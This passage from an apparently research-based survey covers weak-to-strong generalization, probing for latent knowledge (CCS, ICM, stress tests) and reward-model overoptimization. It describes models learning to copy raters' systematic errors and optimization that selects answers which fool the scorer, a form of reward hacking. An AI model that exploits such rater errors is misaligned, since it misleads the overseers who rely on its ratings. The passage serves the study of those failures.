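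Finally, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to the text of each item. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss it fell from about 80% to 5%, although a few tasks still showed real gains. The labels were as accurate as before, and the students knew as much about the subject. This is an extreme case, since items rarely include the rater's verdict, but a short rule such as "raters trust a confident tone" also makes raters' errors easier to copy, to a lesser degree.

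A student model that copies some of its supervisor's errors can still represent the right answers internally, and training on the faulty labels can even make those answers easier to extract. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple classifier to read answers from a model's internal activity. The classifier's accuracy averaged 72% on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on a weaker supervisor's labels. The second figure was noticeably higher than the accuracy of the student's own answers, which repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes, and not far below the 82% achieved by training the whole model on correct labels.

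### Why human errors may be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about human supervision. Their student models had no special reason to know how small language models go wrong. But future models, trained on an enormous amount of human writing, will probably be very good at predicting what people think. Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less, but this might reverse when the supervisors are human, since a larger model is likely to be better at predicting human errors.

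They also worry that their models had probably seen many of the science questions, or similar ones, with correct answers during pretraining. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might never appear in writing, which could make it harder to bring out. The experiment with photographs partly addresses this concern, because DINO was pretrained without category labels and the students built on it still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap.

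The obvious next step is to use human supervisors, and the researchers suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models. There is already some evidence that human errors don't rule the effect out. The image classifier that Wei and colleagues trained on the worst of their Mechanical Turk labels was far more accurate than the labels themselves. But unlike a language model, that classifier had learned nothing about the people who labelled its pictures.

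### When a student must beat its teacher

Researchers have since looked for conditions that guarantee the effect, usually calling the supervisor a teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a student improves on its teacher by at least the amount the two disagree.

Their theorem is about tasks where the answer is a number, such as a score. Let f be the correct scores, w the teacher's and s the student's, and let d(a, b) be the average squared difference between two sets of scores. Then

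$$d(s, f) \le d(w, f) - d(s, w)$$

The left side is the student's error. The right side is the teacher's error minus the *misfit*, which is the amount by which the student fails to match the teacher's labels. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Out of all the scoring rules the student could learn, it finds the one closest to the teacher's labels.
- The correct rule is among those it could learn.
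- If the student could learn two rules, it could also learn any weighted average of them. This holds if developers train only the last layer of a network, which is a common way to adapt a pretrained model.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The rules the student could learn form a convex region, meaning one without dents. The teacher's rule may lie outside this region, and training moves the student to the nearest point inside. From the student's position, the directions to the teacher's rule and to the correct rule are at least a right angle apart. The squared distance between the teacher's rule and the correct rule is therefore at least the squared distance from the student to the teacher's rule plus the squared distance from the student to the correct rule.

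For example, suppose four kinds of answer are equally common. An answer is good if it is true, but the teacher makes a systematic error by also giving some credit for a confident tone.

| Kind of answer | Correct score | Teacher | Student that can't represent tone | Student that can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and confident | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| True and hesitant | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| False and confident | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
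| False and hesitant | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The student that can't represent tone has to give all true answers the same score, and its best fit is the average of the teacher's scores for them. Its misfit is 0.04, and its error is lower than the teacher's by the same amount. The other student matches the teacher perfectly, so its error is the same as the teacher's. Both students could have learned the correct scores, so the difference comes entirely from whether a student can represent the teacher's error.

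A pretrained language model can represent a confident tone, so the theorem guarantees little for predictable human errors. It guarantees even less as models get better at representing such errors. In practice, a student may still do better than the theorem guarantees if training stops before the student finds the closest fit to the labels.

A badly trained student also disagrees with its teacher, but it violates the theorem's first assumption, so disagreement alone isn't a sign of improvement. Charikar and colleagues show that the result still holds approximately when the student has limited data or can only approximate the correct rule. In their experiments, the gain closely matched the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification. They also remove the need for the third assumption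 by averaging several students, with an error that shrinks as the number of students grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits for classification that depend on the teacher's accuracy and how well its stated confidence matches that accuracy. It also warns against training too long on weak labels.

### Correct labels on similar items

Even when a student model can represent an error in its training labels, copying that error may not reduce its overall training loss. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain how correct labels on similar items can outweigh a wrong one.

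In the paper's main example, the teacher is a crude rule for classifying reviews. It marks a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. The rule wrongly marks "an incredible waste of money" as positive but correctly marks "a horrible waste of money" as negative. A student that treats these two phrases as equivalent can't match both labels. If most such phrases have correct labels, the student fits the data best by labeling them all correctly.

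The argument requires *expansion*, meaning that the items the teacher gets wrong have many similar items, or neighbours, that it gets right. It also requires *robustness*, meaning that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. Finally, the teacher must be right more than half the time on each category of item.

A simplified calculation shows how the conditions work together. Among the items with a given true answer, suppose the teacher is wrong on a share α. Any group that makes up a share u of the wrong items has neighbours that make up at least a share cu of the right ones, where c measures expansion. If the student copies the errors in that group, it matches the teacher on an extra αu of the items. But because it treats neighbours alike, it now disagrees with the teacher on at least c(1−α)u others. Copying is therefore a bad bargain if

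$$c > \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, c has to exceed 0.25. Lang and colleagues prove more general versions, in which the student only has to treat most neighbours alike. They also give a way to check for expansion in real data, though their experiments on this are limited.

The outcome depends on which items the student treats as similar. A student that represents a review only by the words it contains can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the rule perfectly. A student that starts from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar representations, does better than the rule.

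The same goes for the false answer "Yangon, definitely", which the raters marked as good. Its neighbours might be other equally confident versions of the same answer. The raters would wrongly approve those too, leaving no correct labels nearby to counter the error. Alternatively, its neighbours might include "Yangon, perhaps", which the raters would probably reject. A student that ignored tone would then have conflicting labels for the same claim, and with enough correct ones it would learn to reject the claim. A student that strongly represents tone can keep the two answers apart and reproduce both labels.

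### Different examples for teacher and student

Teachers often make systematic errors because they rely on a *spurious correlation*, where a feature usually accompanies the right answer but isn't what makes it right. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier may rely too much on the background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses such a teacher mathematically.

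In their model, both the teacher and the student could learn the right rule from enough data, but the student needs fewer examples because it represents the background more simply. A share η_ℓ of the teacher's training images have an unusual background. The teacher then labels images for the student, and a share η_u of those have an unusual background.

If the two shares are equal, the student always beats the teacher once it has enough labels. If they differ, it may not, even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows. For example, if 5% of the teacher's images have unusual backgrounds, raising the student's share from 10% to 50% makes the squared difference 81 times larger. So giving the student a more balanced set of images can reduce its gain, unless the teacher's set becomes more balanced as well.

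Human raters are in a similar position when they learn to judge familiar questions and then rate unfamiliar ones. The comparison is loose because the theorem is about a simplified form of training, but Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with real images.

As a remedy, they propose retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident, using a training method less sensitive to wrong labels. The remedy doesn't require anyone to mark which images are unusual, and it improved results consistently across ten teacher-student pairs. Like the confidence loss, it relies on the student being right when it is confident.

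A student can also learn a feature that its teacher cannot use. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) compares this to recognising a dog by its face, which is easy, or by its tail, which is harder. The teacher is a simple network that can learn only the easy feature. It labels pictures correctly when they show the face, and guesses when they show only the tail. The stronger student sees many correctly labelled pictures that show both, and learns from them what the tail indicates. It can then classify the pictures that show only a tail.

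Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, including enough pictures with both features, the student reaches almost no error on new pictures while still disagreeing with some of its training labels. In their experiments, training it until it fitted every label brought its error back to about the teacher's level, because matching the teacher's bad guesses meant overriding what it had learned. With less data, the student also memorises irrelevant details of individual pictures, which is harmful only below a certain amount of data.

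This clearly explains how a student can surpass its teacher and why stopping early helps. But the teacher's guesses in this model depend on irrelevant details, so they behave almost like random errors, whereas raters who can't check an answer don't guess at random. If the teacher had consistently labelled pictures of tails as cats, the student would have had strong evidence for a false rule.

### Improving the labels before training

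Developers can have the strong model revise the teacher's labels before training on them. In *label refinement*, the model sees several items with the teacher's labels and then labels a new item. Developers collect these new labels and train the model on them.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels leaves an error that more data can't remove. They assume that a language model contains many concepts that could govern its answers, and that alignment changes how often it uses each one. The labelled examples help the model infer which concept the trainers want, but it may infer the wrong one.

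Suppose the trainers want the model to label items by the concept "true", but their examples lead it to use "true" 90% of the time and "sounds right to a non-expert" the other 10%. About 10% of the new labels will follow the second concept, however many items the model relabels. Showing the model more examples at a time could help if they favour "true". But if the examples include the raters' predictable errors, they may fit the second concept better, and more of them would then lead the model to use it more often.

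Somerstep and colleagues prove a similar limit for direct training on weaker models' labels. They also describe a procedure that would converge on the right answers, but call it idealised and possibly impractical. In their test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained no mathematical ability from direct training on weaker models' solutions. Refinement still worked less well than training on solutions from a more capable model.

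Developers can also discard labels that are probably wrong, if they can identify them. Disagreement between labellers can be a sign. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to judge individual steps in reasoning about biology. Several automatic supervisors label each step, and the researchers check whether the supervisors agree on that step and on similar ones. They report that these checks help them get competitive results from fewer labelled steps. Agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the supervisors tend to make different mistakes. Raters who all overrate confident answers will agree on "Yangon, definitely" and on similar answers.

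Uzunoğlu and colleagues get better results by using the teacher's internal activity to choose which labels to keep. Their *trust function* is a small network that uses this activity, as the teacher finishes an answer, to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. They train it on a dataset with known answers, then apply it to other datasets and train the student only on the labels it rates highest. For multiple-choice questions, 98% of the labels it kept were correct.

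| Student | Before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 13 billion parameters | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Filtered labels were statistically as good as correct ones for five of the eight students and better for one. For the OLMo2 student in the table, filtered labels gave 96% of the improvement that correct labels did. Keeping only the labels on which two teachers agreed gave 39% of that improvement.

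Filtering also worked on difficult mathematics questions. Only 69% of the labels that the trust function kept were correct, but students whose teacher was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters still got 91–93% of the benefit of correct labels. Each improved student could also serve as the teacher for a larger one.

These are the strongest results of their kind here, but the method needs correct labels for a similar task. A trust function trained on one set of multiple-choice questions worked well on another set, but it was less accurate on a task with a different format, such as chess.

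The method is also hard to apply to people, because the trust function uses a model's internal activity, and developers can't get the same information from a human rater. They would have to rely on outward signs, such as how sure raters say they are. In the mathematics experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried choosing labels by the teacher's stated confidence. In all four comparisons, this did slightly or clearly worse than choosing labels at random.

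## Finding what a model knows when its labels are wrong

In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, students copied some of their supervisors' errors but still represented better answers internally than they gave. The researchers needed correct labels to extract those answers. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to find a model's *latent knowledge*, the information it represents but doesn't necessarily express, using few or no correct labels.

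### Reading answers from inside a model

The usual tool is a *linear probe*. As a network processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, such as the probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b)}}$$

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for the text x, θ is the list of the probe's weights, and b is a constant. Researchers fit θ and b and leave the model unchanged. A probe does so little computation that, if it is accurate on new questions, the model had probably already computed the answer or something closely related to it.

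In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes can find right answers in models that give wrong ones. They built 12 datasets and used them to fine-tune "quirky" language models, which make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. For example, a model fine-tuned on capital cities might say that Myanmar's capital is Yangon when the prompt mentions Bob, and Naypyidaw when it doesn't.

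They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For instance, if a model's answers scored 0.95 without Bob and 0.35 with him, a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would score about 0.88. Probes on the middle layers were the most independent of what the model said, perhaps because later layers are already preparing the model's answer.

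The best probe used logistic regression, which learns from labelled examples, so this method still needs labels. It may reduce that need, because probes recovered 75% of the gap on questions harder than those they had trained on. Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector of unusual internal activity, which flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

These figures are encouraging, but the design rewards the model for keeping track of the truth. Fine-tuning trained each model on both the true rule and the false one, with a keyword indicating which to use. A model that lost the right answers would have failed whenever Bob was absent. Human raters supply only one set of verdicts, and nothing in the prompt marks the questions they can't judge. A model trained on those verdicts could predict what a rater would say about Myanmar's capital without working out the right answer. The weak-to-strong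 students had no such keyword, so their results suggest that the truth can survive ordinary training on faulty labels too, but they learned from small models' errors, not from people's.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) builds on this work by training a second persona within the model, instead of a separate probe, to report what the model knows. The persona can draw directly on the model's internal states, but because it is also trained, it could have become either a direct translator or a human simulator.

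### Consistency in place of labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way to fit a probe without labels. They reasoned that truth obeys rules of logic that few other features of a text obey. For example, "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), has four steps:

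1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could just detect which word comes last.
4. Fit a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, choosing the weights that minimise the average of

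$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \big[\min(p^+, p^-)\big]^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid that penalty by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises low confidence.

| p⁺ ("Yes" is true) | p⁻ ("No" is true) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
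| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The top two rows have the same loss, so the loss can't distinguish a probe that gets every answer right from one that gets every answer backwards. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate, but identifying it requires correct labels. They also describe a way to choose between the readings that, in principle, needs no labels.

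The CCS experiments covered six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions about a passage. The averages exclude one model because it had trained on nine of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and using the probe.

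A more relevant test began each prompt with wrongly answered questions, which can lead a model to keep answering wrongly. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this case, the activations still seemed to encode the right answers when the model's outputs were wrong.

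### Other features are just as consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the consistency condition does not single out truth. Let h be any feature that divides questions into two groups, with the value 1 for one group and 0 for the other. It could be whether the question has an even number of words. Now take a probe for which p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

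$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \big[\min(h, 1 - h)\big]^2 = 0 + 0$$

No probe can achieve a lower loss, even though this one ignores what the question asks. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, under a slightly corrected version of the loss, one can change any probe to sort questions in any other way without changing its loss. The new probe replaces each probability p with 1 − p wherever the old one disagrees with the desired answer.

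"What these raters would approve" meets the condition as easily as "true" does. A rater who wrongly believes that Yangon is the capital of Myanmar will reject the claim that it isn't. People are mostly consistent on simple pairs of a statement and its negation, even though their beliefs overall aren't perfectly consistent.

The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe could compute every one of them from a real model's activations, or that fitting would find it. Farquhar and colleagues write that which probe the method learns depends on inductive biases. They tested what those biases favour using two versions of T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they included two standard methods that ignore logical consistency. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which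 the data vary most, and *k-means* sorts the data into clusters.

In the simplest experiment, a random half of a set of film reviews had the word "Banana" added to them, and the other half had "Shed". With the original prompts, all the methods separated positive reviews from negative ones well. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and so did many runs of CCS, some with 100% accuracy. The CCS runs differed only in the probe's random starting weights.

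Real data rarely contain anything so odd, so the next experiment used a character's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen verdict from her on each review. The methods learned to predict Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment. In a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated herself emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could match Alice's verdict by detecting whether the same word appears twice in the prompt, without representing her opinion.

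A third experiment comes closer to the errors of human raters. Alice sorted texts by topic and answered correctly except when the text was about a company, which she mislabeled because she disliked capitalism. The prompts gave examples of her answers, but not her answer to the final question. Nearly half the CCS runs predicted her wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic. So a probe fitted without labels can pick up a systematic error from a few examples in the prompt.

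Small changes in the prompt's wording also affected the results. With a plain prompt, the methods did poorly for Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. They did better when the prompt asked the model to interpret questions literally. The model's knowledge presumably didn't change between the prompts, and someone without correct labels would have no principled way to choose between them.

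Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the models' activations did contain the information. CCS and PCA also agreed more often than their accuracies would predict, which suggests that the logical condition contributed little to CCS's results. Burns and colleagues had noticed that the direction of greatest variation often tracks truth. On their datasets, truth happened to be the most *salient feature*, the property of the inputs that the model represented most strongly.

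### Letting a model label its own data

Newer methods use more than the two answers to one question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which looks for labels that make sense together across a whole dataset. Most of the group worked at Anthropic.

The method scores a complete set of labels D in two ways. *Mutual predictability* measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label after seeing all the others. For items xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it is

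$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled items})$$

If the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 90%, the sum of the natural logs of those probabilities is about −10.5. At 60% each, it is about −51. Labels are easier to predict from one another when they follow a concept the model already has than when they follow no pattern.

Marking everything "true" would also be very predictable. ICM therefore counts inconsistencies I(D), such as two different answers to a sum that both carry the label "true", and maximises

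$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where α sets the balance between the two. Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long. ICM starts from about eight random labels and then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label that the model considers most likely given the others, and repairs any inconsistency. It keeps the change if the score improves, and sometimes even if it doesn't, though less and less often as the search goes on. This lets it escape from a bad start. Finally, developers train the model on the labels.

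Wen and colleagues tried ICM on pretrained versions of Llama 3, Meta's openly available model:

| Task | Result of ICM |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | matched training on correct labels |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | matched training on correct labels |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness (Alpaca) | clearly beat training on individual people's labels |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80%, the same as with correct labels; people scored 60% |
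| Choosing poems that mention the sun | no better than chance |

The researchers distrusted their results at first because they were so close to those from training with real labels. They repeated the experiments with the labels removed from the data, and one researcher independently replicated the findings with a different model and codebase.

The TruthfulQA results are strong evidence for the optimists, because the questions target common misconceptions and a model that reproduced popular beliefs would do badly. But the questions had been public for years, so Llama 3 may have seen them with their answers in pretraining.

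The blog-post task avoids that difficulty to some extent, since people have little idea of the answers. Five annotators labelled 48 training examples with only 53.8% accuracy, and prompting the model with those labels failed to bring out what it could do. ICM succeeded without using any human labels. But because the annotators mostly just didn't know the answers, the task doesn't test what happens when people confidently hold a false belief that the model knows well.

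The Alpaca result is harder to interpret because each training label came from one person, while the "correct" labels in the test were the majority votes of four people. A method can therefore beat the individual labels just by removing their random errors. As in OpenAI's reward-modelling task, a model that learned an error most raters share would score better for making it.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers and, using those labels, trained a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. When another Anthropic reward model scored the assistant, it did about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and coding. This shows that the method can work at the scale of a commercial model, but the comparison can't reveal mistakes that the scoring model shares.

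The poem task was designed to make ICM fail. Its rule, to prefer poems about the sun, is clear, but a pretrained model doesn't associate the sun with better poems. ICM can find only concepts that the model already associates with the task.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the role of inductive bias. It measures coherence by description length, so the most coherent labels are those with the shortest description given what the pretrained model has learned. It argues that a pretrained model is the best available starting point because the model approximates the process that generates the data more closely than any alternative. However, the process that generates human text includes people's misconceptions.

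### A stress test from 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual datasets make these methods look better than they are. The data often have no feature more salient than truth, hold equal numbers of true and false items, and include only questions the model can answer. Canavan's group, which included one of the ICM researchers, built datasets that each lack one of these advantages.

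They used the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and asked for verdicts without any written reasoning. They compared these methods:

| Method | How it judges an item | Correct labels used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | asks the model directly | none |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | shows the model examples that it labelled itself, over several rounds | none |
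| CCS | fits a probe to the consistency loss | none |
| PCA | uses the direction in which contrast pairs differ most | none |
| Easy-to-hard probe | learns from statements about which number is larger | easy items only |
| CCS with easy-to-hard training | minimises both losses together | easy items only |
| Ensembles | combine 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions | none, or easy items only |

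They used bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM because earlier work had found that it produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. They used random probes and random example labels as baselines, and prompts and probes with correct labels to show how well each approach could do.

**Salient features other than truth.** Each item in the mathematics test had one correct and one incorrect solution. Canavan and colleagues added a feature to one of the two at random, so it gave no information about which was correct. In one version, they added a statement to the prompt that a professor had given the same answer, which lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered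 accuracy the most because it was the most salient to the model.

Existing features of real text caused similar problems. The LIAR dataset contains statements from a fact-checking website, labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Every method sorted the statements mainly by leaning when the prompt asked about leaning, and every method except the ensembles of PCA directions still did so when the prompt asked which statements were factually correct. On a set of online comments, when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. The PCA ensembles were among the methods that failed on the comments, so no method worked on both datasets.

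**Unbalanced training data.** On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. This makes sense because "Yes" is then always right and "No" always wrong, so subtracting each group's average should also remove the difference between true and false. The same should happen when all the solutions are incorrect, but CCS and PCA then did at least as well as with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising, and the asymmetry remains unexplained.

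In a more realistic test, the task was to judge whether a sequence of ten computer commands was safe or malicious. A monitor that looks for rare attacks will see mostly safe examples, so the researchers made 50%, 99% or 100% of the training data safe. At 99% and 100%, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The balance of the data doesn't affect this probe because it trains only on its own easy items, which are comparisons of numbers. This training transferred well to spotting malicious commands in the larger Llama model, where the probe reached 0.87, but poorly in the smaller one, where it reached 0.67. CCS on balanced data could reach 0.75 with the smaller model.

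*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post about the same experiments, adds that the label-free methods did poorly on the commands even with balanced data. It attributes this partly to salient features such as answer length.

**Questions without a right answer.** The last dataset mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to the political claims. The researchers measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics:

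$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(\text{mathematics scores})}{\text{Var}(\text{all scores, half from each kind})}$$

Relative confidence is 50% if a method scores mathematical and political items in the same way, and approaches 100% if it keeps all its political scores close to the middle. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%.

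The methods failed for different reasons. CCS learned to separate mathematics from politics, which divides this dataset neatly but is unrelated to truth. Bootstrapped prompting did well on the mathematics, but Canavan and colleagues report that it ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, because repeated rounds of self-labelling had turned the model's leaning into a confident rule.

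Canavan and colleagues conclude that no technique performed reliably across the three challenges. Ensembles and combining easy-to-hard training with label-free methods each helped sometimes, but neither fixed the problems. An alternative way of normalising activations, which other researchers had proposed for this purpose, made no appreciable difference when the professor's opinion was present.

The test covers prompts and probes but no method that retrains the whole model, so it leaves out the full ICM procedure and weak-to-strong training. The researchers acknowledge that its mixture of sums and politics is artificial. They also made the test easier by using correct labels for two choices. They chose which layer to probe by how well CCS did on the unmodified mathematics problems, and they decided which end of each label-free probe meant "true" by which gave the better score. A developer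 without correct labels might not even notice that a method had failed, because it would still return confident and consistent answers.

### What a method without labels finds first

Removing the labels removes the evidence that favours the raters' errors over the truth, but also any evidence that favours the truth, so inductive bias alone determines which of the two is learned. In these experiments, the bias was mostly towards the most salient feature. That feature was close to the intended concept on the unmodified mathematics problems and the ordinary film reviews, but on the fact-checked statements it was politics.

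Salience can also vary within a single model. A sentence about a professor made the same Llama model's representation of mathematical correctness harder to find. There is therefore no general answer to whether truth is a model's most salient feature, and success on one dataset is only weak evidence that the method will work on another.

Burns suggested that only a few features resemble truth closely enough to pass the consistency test, so people could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list is short. To predict internet text, a model benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent.

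If the list turns out to be short, a few correct labels might be enough to choose from it. The ensembles weighted by easy items in the stress test are an early version of this idea, and their mixed results show one difficulty. Labels for easy items, such as which of two numbers is larger, can rule out punctuation or political leaning, but they can't rule out a model of the rater, because raters also get these items right.

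The professor's opinion did damage even though the Llama models in the stress test had never trained on human ratings, so their sensitivity to an authority's view must have come from pretraining on text. This is a bad sign because raters defer to authority too, and a developer who discards their labels to avoid this bias may still have a model that learned it from what people write.

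## What training on human ratings has produced

Most of the raters in the experiments so far were stand-ins for people, such as small language models, random label flips, and an invented expert called Alice. There is less evidence about human raters, because someone has to establish which of their ratings were wrong. That evidence is also easy to misread because it mixes two kinds of error: people misjudge answers, and the reward model that imitates them mispredicts what they would choose. Training a model to score highly can make both kinds of error far more common than they were in the ratings.

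### How selection multiplies errors

Suppose one answer in a hundred is bad but has some feature that the scorer strongly favours, so it outscores every good answer. The scorer is right about the other 99, and anyone who checked a random sample would be impressed. A developer then generates 100 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, a method known as *best-of-n sampling*. An overrated answer wins whenever the batch contains at least one, and the chance of that is

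$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

| Answers generated per question | Share of winners that are overrated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect without the large batches, as in the experiments with planted verifier errors. In both cases, the error rate on ordinary answers poorly predicts the error rate after training.

The size of the error matters as well as its frequency. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and the scorer adds a fixed bonus to a random 1% of answers. If the bonus is one standard deviation, one of those answers gets the top score in about 8% of groups of 100. If the bonus is three standard deviations, this happens in about 49% of groups.

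This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth says that the law is about generalisation, not approximation, since only large errors are dangerous. Small errors are harmless because, if no score is off by more than δ, the top-scoring answer is at most 2δ worse than the best one available, however many answers the developer searches. In the worst case, an answer overrated by δ just beats the best answer, which is underrated by δ. Wentworth adds that even large errors can be harmless if they affect only terrible answers that also score terribly, since a search for high scores won't select those answers.

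Tyre doubted that the problem is always one of generalisation. When he was 20, he tried to maximise the number of pages he read per day and drifted towards lighter books. Light books are an ordinary case that his measure covered, but the example still fits the proof because counting pages greatly overrates them. Human ratings can likewise be far off on ordinary answers, such as confident falsehoods.

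Tyre also argued that ratings reward a mixture of looking good and being good, so training should give a model some concern for what is actually good, and that this concern would weigh against ruthless plans. This is plausible when good answers usually win, but in the example above they almost never win once the developer generates 1,000 answers per question.

Readers of the conversation disagreed about whether strong selection for high scores has to go wrong. One of them had proved theorems with Drake Thomas that treat each score as true quality plus error. If the two are independent, and extreme quality is more likely than extreme error, stronger selection keeps finding better answers. Another reader objected that quality and error are rarely independent, which seems right for many of the errors that matter here. A rater's fondness for politeness may have nothing to do with quality, but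 a trick for hiding a mistake can raise the score only of an answer that contains one.

### Errors of the reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of selection using a model in place of human raters. Their 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models on those choices, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

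At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of d inside the brackets, so the score falls more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using batches of up to 1,000 answers, then checked that it held for batches of up to 60,000.

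Well-behaved random errors can't produce that fall. If the score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves, the share of any apparent gain that is real is

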